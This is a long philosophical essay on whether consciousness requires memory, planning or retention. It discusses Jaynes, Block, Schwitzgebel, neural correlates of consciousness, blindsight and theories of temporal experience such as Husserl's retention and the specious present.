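Dennett shows that Jaynes need not have made a simple blunder, but he doesn't show that consciousness is more like baseball than like gravity. A hit counts as a home run only because people have agreed on rules, whereas a toothache would hurt regardless of what people agreed. Baseball is a much better comparison for the habit of telling oneself the story of one's life, which people may well have to learn. But Dennett describes Jaynes's project, in Nagel's terms, as explaining why there is something it is like to be a bricklayer and nothing it is like to be a brick.

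Block later argued that Dennett's claim is either false or banal, depending on what he means by consciousness. If he means experience, the claim is false, because nobody seriously thinks that Helen Keller first experienced eating when she began to learn language at seven. If he means access consciousness, it is also false, because dogs use what they see to guide what they do. If he means some very sophisticated thought about oneself, it is true but banal, since nobody could think of herself as a chairman before there was a concept of a chairman.

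Dennett answered that Block was begging the question, because the dilemma relies on the distinction between experience and access, which Dennett rejects. Block replied that it doesn't depend on that distinction, since Dennett's claim about culture is false or banal for the other senses of "conscious" too. I think Block is right. Dennett can reject Block's list of senses, but he still has to offer a sense in which his claim is both true and surprising.

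### A definition on which no capacity could matter

A definition can also guarantee the opposite conclusion. Suppose somebody defines consciousness as pure feeling, with no essential connection to anything a creature can do. Then consciousness doesn't require memory, attention or perception, because remembering, attending and perceiving are all things a creature does. On this definition, a doorknob might be in pain without noticing the pain, remembering it or wanting it to end. Perhaps we can't rule that out, but we haven't learned anything about memory by choosing this definition.

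Philosophers' zombies, which behave exactly like us but have no experience, can encourage this mistake. Polger and Flanagan (1995) connect the zombie idea's popularity with "conscious inessentialism", roughly the view that a creature could do everything intelligent that we do without being conscious. If zombies are possible, memory and planning don't guarantee experience, but they could still be necessary for it.

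A very thin definition also makes testing impossible. Some people say that experiences have "qualia", meaning qualities that are ineffable, private and directly known only to the person who has them. *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, a blog post about an argument by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, points out that someone who defines qualia like this can't then expect a scientific test to settle which creatures have them.

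### Starting from examples

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tries to avoid both mistakes by defining consciousness by example rather than analysing it. One might explain "furniture" the same way, by saying that tables, chairs and lamps count but doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners don't. His positive examples include seeing a page, picturing the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear on the road and dreaming. His negative examples include the growth of one's fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and one's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when one isn't thinking about it. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

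Schwitzgebel thinks that defining consciousness by its supposed components at this stage would "beg the question" against anyone who doubts that those are the components. In his example, a snail that reacts to a touch on its eyestalk would be conscious by definition if "conscious" meant "sensitive to stimuli", but unconscious by definition if it meant "able to report one's mental processes by sophisticated introspection". He wants a concept that lets us wonder, at least for a while, whether the snail is conscious.

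The method assumes that the examples have something important in common. If they don't, the definition picks out nothing. It also assumes that one concept is much more obvious than any other that fits. Memory causes a difficulty for this second assumption, because Schwitzgebel's readers have to recognise their own experiences, and for thoughts and desires he asks for examples that they can "vividly remember or create". So every example from a reader's own life comes from someone who can remember or imagine, and "experience" and "experience in a creature with a memory" fit the examples equally well.

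Schwitzgebel considers a similar problem about attention. Some researchers think that people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, while others think they feel them only when they attend to them. His examples of consciousness don't settle this question, and he says that he means whichever concept of consciousness leaves it open. He could say the same about memory. This is a good answer, as long as nobody later treats the fact that all the examples come from creatures with memories as evidence that consciousness requires memory.

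The negative examples need more care. One is a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another image masks it. Schwitzgebel says the viewer has no visual experience of the picture, even if it affects her behaviour later. That may be right, but she might have had a very brief experience and lost it before she could report it. Someone who thinks there can be experience without memory should probably leave this case undecided and use a safer example, such as growing fingernails.

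Schwitzgebel's later *AI and Consciousness* (2026) has a chapter on ten possibly essential features of consciousness, followed by one against introspective and conceptual arguments that such features really are essential. His essay *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* gives one reason for doubting introspection. Experience may seem unified, and it may seem definite whether one is having a particular experience, only because introspection and memory impose that unity and definiteness. If so, a feature may seem essential because of how people check for it.

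### Water and H2O

Examples only pick out what people are talking about. Researchers may later want to say what consciousness *is*, and the usual model for this is water. People could identify water by pointing to rain, lakes and wells long before they knew any chemistry. Chemists then found that this stuff was H2O, so people can now say that a clear liquid without hydrogen is not water, however much it looks like it. This differs from the penguin argument because the chemists' reasons for identifying water with H2O did not depend on excluding that liquid.

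In the analogy from *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, medieval scientists disagree about what "water" means. Some define it by properties such as density and boiling point, some as the stuff that fills the oceans and falls as rain, and some as anything that looks watery. When a team makes pure ethanol, the last group concludes that water need not be H2O or have any particular composition. They may be right about watery-looking liquids, but the ethanol doesn't show that rain could have a different composition. The post recommends keeping these definitions separate and treating each new case as stronger or weaker evidence, not as a decisive refutation.

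Its author applies the same method to consciousness, which he identifies as whatever enables human beings to report on themselves, control their attention, and feel pleasure and pain. He accepts that several separate things might play this role, in which case he might give up the concept. *Reducing the Phenomenal*, a post on the Brains Blog, proposes that phenomenal consciousness just is a kind of information that the brain broadcasts widely to its other systems, and that people have two ways of thinking about this one thing. If the evidence supported that, we could legitimately conclude that a creature without any such broadcast wasn't conscious.

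One worry is that the concept of an experience may be unlike the concept of water. Defenders of this kind of identification often say that when a person thinks of a pain as "this", she merely refers to it, and her concept doesn't describe what the pain is like. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* argues that this proposal has a deep problem. It does seem odd to say that someone with a toothache has learned only that the toothache is there.

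Nearly all the uncontroversial examples of consciousness come from people who can remember, imagine and plan, so a definition based on them could include a capacity that consciousness doesn't require. Similarly, if chemists had taken all their water from the sea, they might have decided that salt was part of what water is, and refused to count rain. Chemists can boil seawater, collect the steam and check that what condenses still behaves like water. Researchers need a similar test for consciousness before they can put memory into its definition.

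### Changing the definition and the cases together

Researchers can revise either the definition or their judgments about the examples. Suppose a researcher believes that consciousness requires episodic memory, and then meets LSJ. She can give up the view, weaken it so that a few seconds of memory are enough, or deny that LSJ is conscious. If she denies that LSJ is conscious, she has to explain how an unconscious person can hold a conversation. If she weakens the view, she can't count LSJ's case as evidence for the new version, because she adopted that version to fit the case.

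People can keep revising a definition for a long time without changing much of the idea behind it. Patricia Churchland's *Consciousness: The Transmutation of a Concept* (1983) describes how people could accept that some mental states were unconscious but keep most of their older idea of the mind, by saying that only the "naughty and nasty bits" sometimes escaped introspection, and not serious thinking. A researcher can guard against this by writing down beforehand which cases would change her mind. If she can't think of any, her answer probably comes from her definition.

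The problem is harder for minds very unlike our own. Sleutels (2013), in *Fringe Mind Strategies*, discusses Jaynes's bicameral people as an example, and finds difficulties both with stretching our mental concepts to cover such minds and with giving the concepts up. If Jaynes describes the people in the *Iliad* correctly, there may be no perfect words for their minds. But we could still describe what these people could and couldn't do, and then ask separately whether they felt pain.

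### When a capacity may go into the definition

It is fine to define a kind of consciousness by a capacity if that capacity is what one wants to discuss. Access consciousness, for example, is named for the capacity that defines it, so nobody needs evidence that it requires a content to be available. Jaynes's definition would be equally acceptable for a history of self-narration, and it is an interesting question whether Bronze Age people thought of their lives as stories.

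A capacity can also serve as a practical test. A doctor might take a patient's ability to follow instructions as good evidence that he is conscious. This does no harm as long as she doesn't take failure as proof that he isn't, since he may be deaf or paralysed. Finally, if researchers ever identify consciousness with some process, as chemists identified water with H2O, they can include in the definition whatever capacities that process involves. They would first have to show that those capacities are part of the process and don't just accompany it, as salt accompanies water in the sea.

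In each of these cases, readers can check the conclusion by replacing the word "conscious" with its definition. Harnad (2008), in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices*, says that Jaynes's humanitarian convictions would have kept him from ever kicking a dog, although his theory implies that dogs are unconscious because they have no language. With Jaynes's definition substituted for the word, the theory implies only that dogs don't tell themselves stories about their lives. That is probably true, but dogs could still feel pain when kicked.

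## Separating what makes up consciousness from what accompanies it

Even if researchers avoided circular definitions, found a fair test of consciousness, and discovered that every creature with a memory is conscious and every creature without one is not, memory might still not be part of consciousness. Two street lamps on the same timer turn on and off together, but neither is part of the other. Watching them longer won't reveal how they are wired, so somebody has to unscrew one bulb and see whether the other lamp stays lit.

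A perfect correlation between memory and consciousness would have at least four possible explanations. Memory might be part of what consciousness is. It might be a causal precondition, if brains have to store something before they can experience anything. Consciousness might produce memory, since people mostly remember what they experienced. Or something else, such as a particular kind of brain wiring, might produce both. All four would explain the same correlation, but they can have different implications for what would happen to a conscious creature that lost its memory.

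### Before and after an experience

Neuroscientists have a small-scale version of this problem. In a typical experiment, they show someone the same faint picture many times and compare her brain activity when she sees it with her brain activity when she misses it. They hope the difference is the "neural correlate" of seeing the picture, the brain activity that directly corresponds to the experience. *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) and *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (de Graaf, Hsieh and Sack, 2012) argue that the difference also includes prerequisites, which help to bring the experience about, and consequences, which follow from it.

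A prerequisite of an experience can occur before the experience begins. Aru and colleagues describe an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the brain sometimes made people see a flash of light. Whether they saw it depended partly on their alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats about ten times a second. A flash was 15% more likely if the pulse came at one point in the wave than if it came at the opposite point. The state of the rhythm before the pulse can't be part of the experience of the flash, because it came before the flash.

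Aru and colleagues' best example of a consequence of consciousness involves memory. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus, fire when a person says she recognised a picture and don't fire when she says she didn't. A researcher could sort the trials correctly from these neurons alone. But people who have lost this region still see things from moment to moment, and fail only to form lasting memories of them. Aru and colleagues conclude that the neurons store the experience rather than produce it.

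A scientist who studied only healthy brains could easily have concluded that these neurons were part of seeing. But patients who lack them still say what they see, which suggests that the neurons accompany seeing without being part of it. This conclusion depends on trusting the patients' reports, and anyone who thinks consciousness requires forming new memories would have to explain those reports in another way.

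De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, explain that if the brain activity that directly corresponds to an experience somehow occurred without its usual prerequisites, the experience would be the same. This may happen in dreams, when a person sees an apple without any light reaching her eyes. An experience can even more easily occur without its consequences. De Graaf and Sack imagine someone who is always reminded of a long-lost friend by pictures of beaches. The memory is a result of seeing the beach, not part of seeing it.

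*Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* describes the consequences of an experience as "sufficient-but-not-necessary", whereas de Graaf and Sack say that they are neither. The disagreement is probably about wording. Something that happens only after an experience is excellent evidence that the experience occurred, but it doesn't cause the experience.

Aru and colleagues suggest that the same problem may affect comparisons between whole states, such as waking and deep sleep. People who are awake also think, consult their memories and form intentions. A list of the differences between the two states would therefore include memory, imagination and planning, even if all three are consequences of being conscious.

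Researchers can sometimes remove a consequence of consciousness and see what is left. In *A new no-report paradigm*, Hesse and Tsao (2020) showed macaques a different picture in each eye. This causes binocular rivalry, in which the viewer sees first one picture and then the other. The researchers used eye movements to work out which picture a monkey was seeing, so it never had to report anything. The activity of many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area that helps to recognise faces, still changed with what the monkey saw, so these neurons were probably not just preparing a report. But the monkeys still had their memories, so the experiment can't show whether seeing depends on memory.

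### Miller's problem

Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, points out that the standard definition of a neural correlate, which comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, requires a system's state to be minimally sufficient for an experience, but not necessary for it. So even if scientists removed every prerequisite and consequence and found the smallest set of brain events that is enough for some experience, this would not show that another creature needs the same brain events, or the capacities that go with them.

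The psychiatric researcher Steven Miller raises a further difficulty in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* (2014). He argues that scientists really want to know what consciousness consists of, but have no evident way of distinguishing this from what merely correlates with it. He compares this to Jenga, a game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower and try to keep it standing. The blocks left near the end of the game are enough for a tower, but the blocks the players removed were also part of the original tower.

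This limits what cases like LSJ's can show. If she is conscious, then a person can be conscious without being able to remember events from their past. But such memories may still have been part of her consciousness before her illness, a part she could lose while remaining conscious.

In *The correlation/constitution distinction problem*, Miller suggests that scientists could make some progress by stimulating one part of the brain while inhibiting another. For example, suppose stimulating area A makes a person see a flash. Area A may be part of the experience, or it may only switch on area B. If scientists can silence A and still produce the same flash by stimulating B, A isn't necessary for seeing the flash. Miller thinks that combining the two methods might identify some of the activity that makes up consciousness, but not all of it.

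Philosophers can also agree about a correlation and disagree about what it means. Suppose that whenever someone has an experience, its content is available to many systems in her brain. Dennett, in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, says that this availability *is* consciousness, and warns against treating it as the cause of something further. He compares it to fame, since a singer whom everybody knows doesn't need anything else to be famous. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, contrasts this with the view that consciousness is the biological process that makes contents available. On that view, making contents available is the function of the process, and perhaps the process could sometimes occur without performing it. Finding the same correlation in more people wouldn't help to decide between these views.

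### The patient who doesn't reach for the water

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of his visual field. Some of these patients have "blindsight". If an experimenter shows one of them a line in the blind area, he says that he sees nothing, but if she asks him to guess whether the line is vertical or horizontal, he is usually right. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind area. (As Block notes, this takes some poetic licence, because these patients probably can't make out shapes well enough to pick out a glass.)

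Several philosophers and psychologists have used such patients to argue about what consciousness is for. In his 1995 paper, Block calls this the "target reasoning":

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
2. He doesn't use the information about it in reasoning, in speech or in deciding what to do.
3. Therefore consciousness has the function of making information available for these purposes.

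The philosopher Robert Van Gulick makes a similar argument about planning. He relies on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's descriptions of people who had epileptic seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano. They carried on mechanically, but they could make few decisions without a precedent and remembered nothing afterwards. Penfield called them unconscious, and Van Gulick takes this to illustrate how important conscious experience is for making and carrying out plans.

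Block objects that the argument uses "conscious" in two senses. The patient with blindsight presumably has no experience of the glass, but he also lacks access consciousness of it, because the information doesn't reach the systems that control reasoning, speech and deliberate action. That lack of access is enough to explain why he stays thirsty. People obviously need access to information to plan with it, but it isn't obvious that they also need to experience it, and the argument gets from access to experience only by using the same word for both.

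Block allows that the conclusion may be true. Perhaps the patient has no access because he has no experience, which would give experience an important function. But access might produce experience instead, or something else might produce both. Block imagines a "superblindsighter", who spontaneously knows that there is an X in his blind area and can reason about it, but says it isn't like seeing. This person would have access without visual experience. Block found no real examples, which he takes as a sign that access and experience are closely related in some way.

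The epilepsy cases are weaker, because there is little reason to think that experience was missing. One of Penfield's patients threaded his way through a crowd. Block suggests that he saw the people he was avoiding, and that a red wall on his route home would have looked different to him from a green one. His amnesia doesn't settle this, since he couldn't report the walk whether or not he had experienced it.

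An argument that planning needs consciousness, even if it worked, would not show that consciousness requires planning. Even if experience evolved because it helped animals to plan, it might still occur in animals that can't.

### Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment

If experience and access are different, someone might have an experience to which she has no access. Cohen and Dennett (2011) argue in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* that no science could ever study such an experience. They imagine surgeons who isolate the parts of a man's brain that process colour. These parts behave exactly as before, but they can't send signals to the areas responsible for language, attention or decisions. The rest of his visual system works normally.

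The surgeons show him a red apple. He recognises it as an apple, but says that he isn't having any experience of colour. If red used to excite him, it no longer does, because an emotional reaction would itself be a kind of access. Some theories identify the experience of colour with what happens inside the colour areas. According to these theories, he is experiencing red and doesn't know it. Cohen and Dennett ask what could possibly show that the theories are wrong, if his denial can't. Their argument goes roughly like this:

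1. Scientists can learn about a person's experiences only through the products of cognitive functions, such as speech or pressing a button.
2. An experience isolated from all cognitive functions would have no such products.
3. So no experiment could confirm or refute a claim that there is such an experience.
4. A scientific theory must make claims that experiments could confirm or refute.
5. So a scientific theory of consciousness must not separate experience from function.

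Cohen and Dennett do not think consciousness requires behaviour. They consider a completely paralysed patient who cannot move even his eyes. On their view he is still conscious, because he can attend to what he hears and store some of it in working memory, and he could act on it if he were able to move.

One reply is that the argument limits what scientists can find out but doesn't imply that an isolated experience is impossible. The man's denial shows that the parts of his brain that control his speech have no access to colour, which is what the surgeons set out to achieve. Cohen and Dennett also consider connecting the colour areas to a new system that can select thoughts and describe them. They expect this system to report colours, but only because the areas would have gained functions that are crucial for consciousness. They can't test this either, because a report of colour after the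 connection doesn't show whether there was any experience before it. The reply doesn't answer their whole challenge, though, because someone who says that the isolated areas have an experience still has to give a reason for thinking so.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that experience arises when visual areas send signals back and forth, before the frontal cortex gets involved. He agrees that people need attention, memory or inner speech to know whether they are having an experience. But a defender of his theory could argue for it indirectly. Physicists have never taken a sample from the centre of the sun, but they believe that hydrogen fuses there because theories they have tested elsewhere imply it. Likewise, if back-and-forth signalling explained every detail of the experiences that people report, it might be reasonable to infer that experience also occurs when the signalling is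 present but nobody can report it.

This reply is limited because everyone who reports an experience has the cognitive functions as well as the signalling. The signalling might be only a prerequisite for consciousness, or only one part of it. So the indirect argument shows that a theory like Lamme's could have evidence in its favour, but it leaves unanswered Cohen and Dennett's question about why the signalling should count as conscious on its own.

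Block's 1995 paper supports two more replies. First, he objects to identifying experience with whatever people can consciously control, because this rules out by definition any experience that has no later effects. He compares this to an article that defined a scientific paper's quality as its number of citations. Second, he gives a possible example of experience without access. A woman deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been making a deafening noise outside for some time. Block thinks she heard it all along but gained access to it only at noon.

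The point about citations holds even if nobody can improve on the measure. The drill example is less convincing. Block defines access consciousness as having content that is *poised* for use. The noise may have been poised for use all morning, since she could have mentioned it if anyone had asked. Cohen and Dennett would add that she was probably giving it some attention. They think people spread a little attention over things outside their main focus, which gives them a coarse impression of their surroundings, and they explain George Sperling's experiments with briefly flashed letters in a similar way.

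Cohen and Dennett make a strong case against confidently attributing experiences to brain areas that are cut off from everything else. But LSJ, babies and dogs are not cut off like this. A baby who cries when a nurse pricks his heel is attending to something and reacting to it, even if he can't remember last week or plan for tomorrow. In Cohen and Dennett's argument, experience requires some cognitive function, and they mention attention, working memory and decision-making as candidates. They give no special role to imagination or memory of one's own past, and they don't say how much planning a decision has to involve.

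### What a single case can show

In real patients, damage sometimes removes one thing and leaves another, and researchers call this a dissociation. Let C be any capacity that somebody claims is necessary for consciousness. There are four possible kinds of case:

| | Conscious | Not conscious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has C | Compatible with C being necessary or unnecessary | C is not sufficient |
| Lacks C | C is not necessary | Compatible with C being necessary or unnecessary |

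One clear case of a conscious creature without a capacity such as planning refutes the claim that consciousness requires that capacity. The opposite case, in which the capacity is present without consciousness, is much less relevant. De Graaf and Sack describe a patient with blindsight who consciously saw movement on only one side, although the brain's motion areas responded almost equally to movement on either side. So the measured activity was not enough for consciously seeing movement, but it might still be necessary. Similarly, an unconscious machine that could plan a journey would show only that planning isn't enough for consciousness.

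LSJ's case can't refute the claim that a brain needs memory to become conscious in the first place. It also leaves open whether memory affects what experiences are like. Block points out that appreciating a great wine takes training, and that people who go barefoot in the Himalayas have different feet from people who wear tight shoes all day. Culture affects both experience and feet without creating either. Similarly, memory may change how a wine tastes without being necessary for tasting anything.

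Finding no conscious creatures that lack C is much weaker evidence, since a test can miss them. Block imagines an animal that can no longer reason or rationally control its actions but still has experiences. Observers might easily conclude, wrongly, that it had stopped having experiences.

### Residual capacities

Illness and injury seldom remove a capacity completely, so neither of the following cases clearly shows that access is possible without experience. Helen, a monkey who had lost nearly all of her visual cortex, could sometimes get around as if she could see, but Block notes that she had some visual cortex left and may have seen a little. A man known as GY sometimes knew that there was something in his blind area while claiming to see nothing, but he seems to have had some kind of sensation.

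An apparent case of consciousness without C can have the same problem if traces of memory, imagination or planning remain. Some tests also fail to detect what a patient can do. Block reports a study of people with alexia who could read only by working out one letter at a time. They were better at guessing words shown for a quarter of a second than words shown for two seconds. Perhaps the longer time encouraged them to try to read the letters, which interfered with whatever had helped them guess.

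A score of zero on a short memory test is also poor evidence that a patient has no memories of past events left, because she could score zero by chance. Suppose she can still remember one event in five. If researchers ask her about ten events, and her chances on each are independent, the probability that she remembers none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With fifty events, the probability falls to about 1 in 70,000.

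Pointing to a patient's remaining abilities can't defend every claim about what consciousness requires. If the claim is that consciousness requires the ability to remember particular events, then LSJ's vocabulary and improved viola playing are irrelevant. Anyone who replies that she must have some faint trace of episodic memory should say how much is necessary and how a test could detect it. Otherwise they can say the same about every patient, and the claim no longer depends on the evidence.

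### Tulving's doctrine of concordance

In 1989, Tulving criticised what he called the "doctrine of concordance", an assumption he thought psychologists were making without noticing. The assumption is that a person's mental processes, behaviour and experience generally agree, so researchers can measure one and infer the others. Schwartz and Cleary (2025) argue in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* that parts of memory research still depend on it.

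Tulving gave several counterexamples. Amnesic patients can show priming from things they saw earlier without any feeling of remembering them. Healthy people can recognize a word from an earlier list whether they remember seeing it or just know it was there. People can also have a feeling of recollection without having retrieved anything.

Schwartz later proposed, with Tulving's approval, that one process may produce the behaviour and another the experience. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue fails to retrieve it because she can't reach its sound. Her feeling that she is about to get it may come from something else, such as the familiarity of the question or related facts that have come to mind. If so, a psychologist would be wrong to treat the strength of the feeling as a measure of how close the person is to the word.

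This should make us careful about inferring experience from successful performance, or its absence from failure. But these examples only separate remembering from the feeling of remembering. An amnesic patient who has no feeling of recollection still sees the word in front of her, so her case doesn't show that she could have experiences without any memory. Researchers also learn about these feelings by asking people, so they have to assume that people's reports mostly match their experiences. Schwartz and Cleary accept that process, behaviour and experience often go together, but they object to assuming this without checking.

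### Judging a case

For any patient, animal or experiment that someone offers as evidence about whether consciousness requires C, it helps to ask:

1. Which capacity is missing, and did anyone look for traces of it with a sensitive enough test?
2. Did the subject have this capacity earlier in life?
3. What is the evidence that the subject is or isn't conscious, and could a conscious subject without C have passed the same test?
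4. Does the evidence concern experience, or only access to information?
5. If C and consciousness come apart, which one is present without the other?
6. If they don't come apart, could C be a prerequisite or a consequence of consciousness, or could something else produce both?

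## Memory over seconds

LSJ cannot describe anything she did last week, but she can follow a sentence to its end, so she must retain information for at least a few seconds. There are two separate arguments that consciousness requires this much memory. One is based on the experience of time. It seems that nobody could hear a melody if each note vanished completely from the mind before the next one arrived. The other is based on attention, and its conclusion is that people are conscious only of what is available to working memory. The argument from time concerns memory of roughly the last second, while working memory lasts rather longer, so one argument could fail even if the other succeeds.

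### Hearing one note after another

Someone who hears a robin at dawn and a nightingale late in the evening has had one experience after another, but she hasn't heard the nightingale follow the robin. James made the general point: "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." What else has to happen for a person who hears *do* and then *re* to hear *re* as coming after *do*?

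Seeing something move takes more than having experiences close together in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes an example from the philosopher Barry Dainton. Five people stand in a line facing a tennis match with their eyes closed, and each in turn opens her eyes for an instant. Together they have five glimpses in quick succession, but none of them sees the ball move. If one person's glimpses were equally isolated from each other, she wouldn't see it move either.

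Many philosophers have concluded that a listener must be aware of both notes together, and have taken "together" to mean "at the same moment". Izchak Miller named this the Principle of Simultaneous Awareness. It holds that anyone who is aware of a succession is aware of the whole succession at a single moment. Phillips (2018), in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, explains how the principle leads to memory:

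1. A woman hears *re* as coming after *do*.
2. By the principle, there is a moment at which she is aware of both notes.
3. She isn't hearing both notes at that moment, or they would sound like a chord.
4. So she must be aware of *do* in some other way, and the obvious candidate is memory.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a simple version of this view. He thought that we sense only where a moving body is now and remember where it was before. He therefore accepted that, strictly speaking, nobody sees anything move.

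Michael Tye objects that this explanation is circular. When *mi* follows *do* and *re*, the listener is supposed to remember *do* followed by *re*. But she can remember that succession only if she experienced it, and memory was meant to explain that experience. Phillips replies that the theory has already explained it, because the listener experienced *do* followed by *re* a moment earlier, when she heard *re* while remembering *do*.

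Phillips thinks a simpler objection, which C. D. Broad made famous, is fatal to Reid's version. Seeing the second hand of a clock move is quite different from noticing that the hour hand has moved. A man who looks at the clock at four and remembers that the hour hand was at three sees one position and remembers another. On Reid's theory, that is enough for seeing motion, but the man doesn't see the hour hand moving.

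### Retention and the specious present

Defenders of the argument therefore say that hearing a melody requires retention, which James called primary memory, and not ordinary recollection. James borrowed the phrase "specious present" from E. R. Clay for the short stretch of time people experience as present, even though most of it is already over. To someone listening to a song, all the notes of a bar seem present. James compared this stretch to a boat, with "a bow and a stern". He thought people perceive the whole stretch at once, including the order of events within it, rather than perceiving one end, then the other, and inferring that time has passed in between.

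Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical movement called phenomenology, developed a more detailed account in lectures from 1904 onwards. In his view, a person listening to a tune has three kinds of awareness at every moment. "Primal impression" is awareness of the note sounding now. "Retention" is awareness of the notes that have just gone, as just past. "Protention" is an expectation of what comes next, which may be precise if she knows the tune, or only a vague sense that something will follow. As the tune continues, she is aware of the retained notes as further in the past, so when the third note sounds, she retains the second as just past and the first as a little further back.

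Husserl distinguished retention from faint perception. When a violinist stops playing, the string may go on ringing softly. The listener hears the ringing as a quiet sound in the present, while she retains the earlier note as loud and past. Husserl also denied that retention is a form of imagination, the faculty Kant had relied on here.

Dainton complains that Husserl says what retention isn't and what it achieves, but doesn't explain how retention achieves this. The complaint seems fair, although Husserl's defenders can reply that every theory has to take something as basic.

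### Is retention a kind of memory?

If retention isn't memory, the argument doesn't show that consciousness requires memory. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee thinks a very brief experience can represent a longer stretch of time, just as a sentence about a whole afternoon takes only a few seconds to read. On his view, the experience can represent *do* as earlier than *re* without representing *do* as past or preserving anything from a previous experience. It may even include events that no previous experience presented.

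An illusion called the cutaneous rabbit shows how this last possibility might arise. Experimenters deliver five quick taps at a person's wrist, five between the wrist and the elbow, and five at the elbow. She feels a series of evenly spaced taps travelling up her arm, as if a small rabbit were hopping along it. Yet when the second tap arrives at her wrist, her brain has no information that later taps will land further up. The philosopher Rick Grush suggests that she does feel the second tap at her wrist, but that her brain then revises its account of what happened. Her later experience represents the tap as having come from further up the arm, and this is the version she remembers. If so, she has a "retention" of a tap that she never felt in that place. Dainton suggests instead that the brain waits briefly before producing any experience, so that she gives the same report but feels each tap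 only once, in the revised place.

Phillips argues that retention is a form of memory even on views like Lee's. He suggests that all forms of memory preserve some past psychological success, such as having perceived something. When a woman hears *re* as following *do*, the way she hears *re* preserves her earlier awareness of *do*. Phillips recognises that this can't be right if she never heard *do*. He proposes to cover such cases with a weaker claim, that experience of time requires memory or apparent memory.

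The weaker claim may well be true, but it no longer requires anyone to have kept anything from the past. Suppose a creature comes into existence at noon with its brain in exactly the state of a listener who is hearing *re* after *do*. If Lee is right, it hears *re* as following *do*, although there was no *do*, so its memory is only apparent. Husserl would say this creature is impossible, or at least that it could not have the listener's experience. He held that anyone aware of a succession must really have had a succession of experiences, even if she was hallucinating the notes.

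Husserl thinks people can experience succession only because their experiences succeed one another, while Lee, Grush and Tye think a single experience with the right content is enough. Phillips considers this the most important disagreement in the debate. The argument from time establishes a requirement for real memory only if Husserl's side is right, and the Principle of Simultaneous Awareness doesn't settle which side is right, since both could accept it.

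### Doing without retention

In 1897 the psychologist William Stern rejected the principle, calling it a "dogma". He agreed that a listener has to be aware of *do* and *re* together, but denied that there has to be a single moment when she is aware of both. Her awareness takes time, and different parts of it present different notes, just as a bridge touches both banks of a river although no single plank does. Philosophers call this the extensional view. On this view, the argument fails at its second step, so memory isn't needed to explain how she is aware of *do* while hearing *re*.

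The view has to explain what happens when a tune lasts longer than a single stretch of awareness. John Foster imagines a listener who can take in three notes at a time. She experiences *do-re-mi*, then *re-mi-so*, then *mi-so-fa*, so she seems to hear *mi* three times. Foster answers that the stretches overlap by sharing parts, which Bertrand Russell had also suggested. Her hearing of *mi* is a single event that belongs to all three stretches, so she hears it once.

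Being experienced together isn't transitive. A listener who can take in only two notes at a time experiences *do* together with *re*, and *re* with *mi*, but not *do* with *mi*. If the relation were transitive, everything she had heard since waking up would still be part of her present experience at bedtime.

Some philosophers doubt that this avoids memory. Simon Prosser says he can't tell what it would be like for experiences at different times to be joined in this way, unless the earlier one were retained in short-term memory. Phillips argues that the joining may count as a form of memory, because the listener's present experience depends on her past experience. But memory in this very minimal sense doesn't require her to store anything, or to be aware of *do* while she hears *re*, so Dainton could accept the label without changing his theory.

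Philippe Chuard avoids the requirement differently, by denying that anyone directly experiences change. He thinks that a stream of consciousness is a rapid series of still snapshots, and that people only seem to perceive movement. He uses memories of earlier snapshots to help explain this illusion, but on his view a single snapshot could be conscious without memory. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory, also describe the stream of consciousness as a succession of separate snapshots, each lasting about a tenth of a second.

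Most people would say that hearing a melody doesn't seem like a series of snapshots. One illusion makes the snapshot view a little easier to believe. If someone stares at a waterfall and then looks at the bank beside it, part of the bank seems to flow upwards without getting any higher. Robin Le Poidevin suggests that one mechanism in the brain registers pure motion, while another uses short-term memory to compare an object's positions. If he is right, perhaps a momentary experience can seem to contain motion without representing an earlier position. C. A. McKenna objects that the bank must appear to persist for some time to seem to move at all. Le Poidevin's suggestion is also about vision, and it isn't clear that anything similar would explain how people hear a tune.

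These views may be less distinct than they sound. Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, warns that it is surprisingly hard to say exactly what separates them. But they do disagree about whether a listener must retain a note after it has ended. Introspection doesn't obviously favour one answer, because all of the views try to explain the same impression of a tune.

### From melodies to every experience

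Even if hearing a melody requires retention, it doesn't follow that every experience does. The Principle of Simultaneous Awareness concerns awareness of succession and duration, so it doesn't apply to a flash of pain that seems neither to change nor to last. Someone could accept the argument about *do* and *re* and still think that a creature without retention could feel that pain.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy tried to close this gap. He pointed out that even an experience that doesn't change is constantly renewed. When a man stares at a blank wall for a minute, his experience at the end of the minute isn't a leftover from the beginning, because new parts of it have been happening all along. Phillips reports that O'Shaughnessy considered awareness of change essential to all conscious experience, and thought it involved a primitive form of memory. The argument might go like this:

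1. Every experience is a process, and new parts of it are always taking place.
2. Anyone who has an experience is aware of this renewal.
3. To be aware of the renewal is to be aware of a succession.
4. Awareness of succession requires retention.
5. Therefore every experience requires retention.

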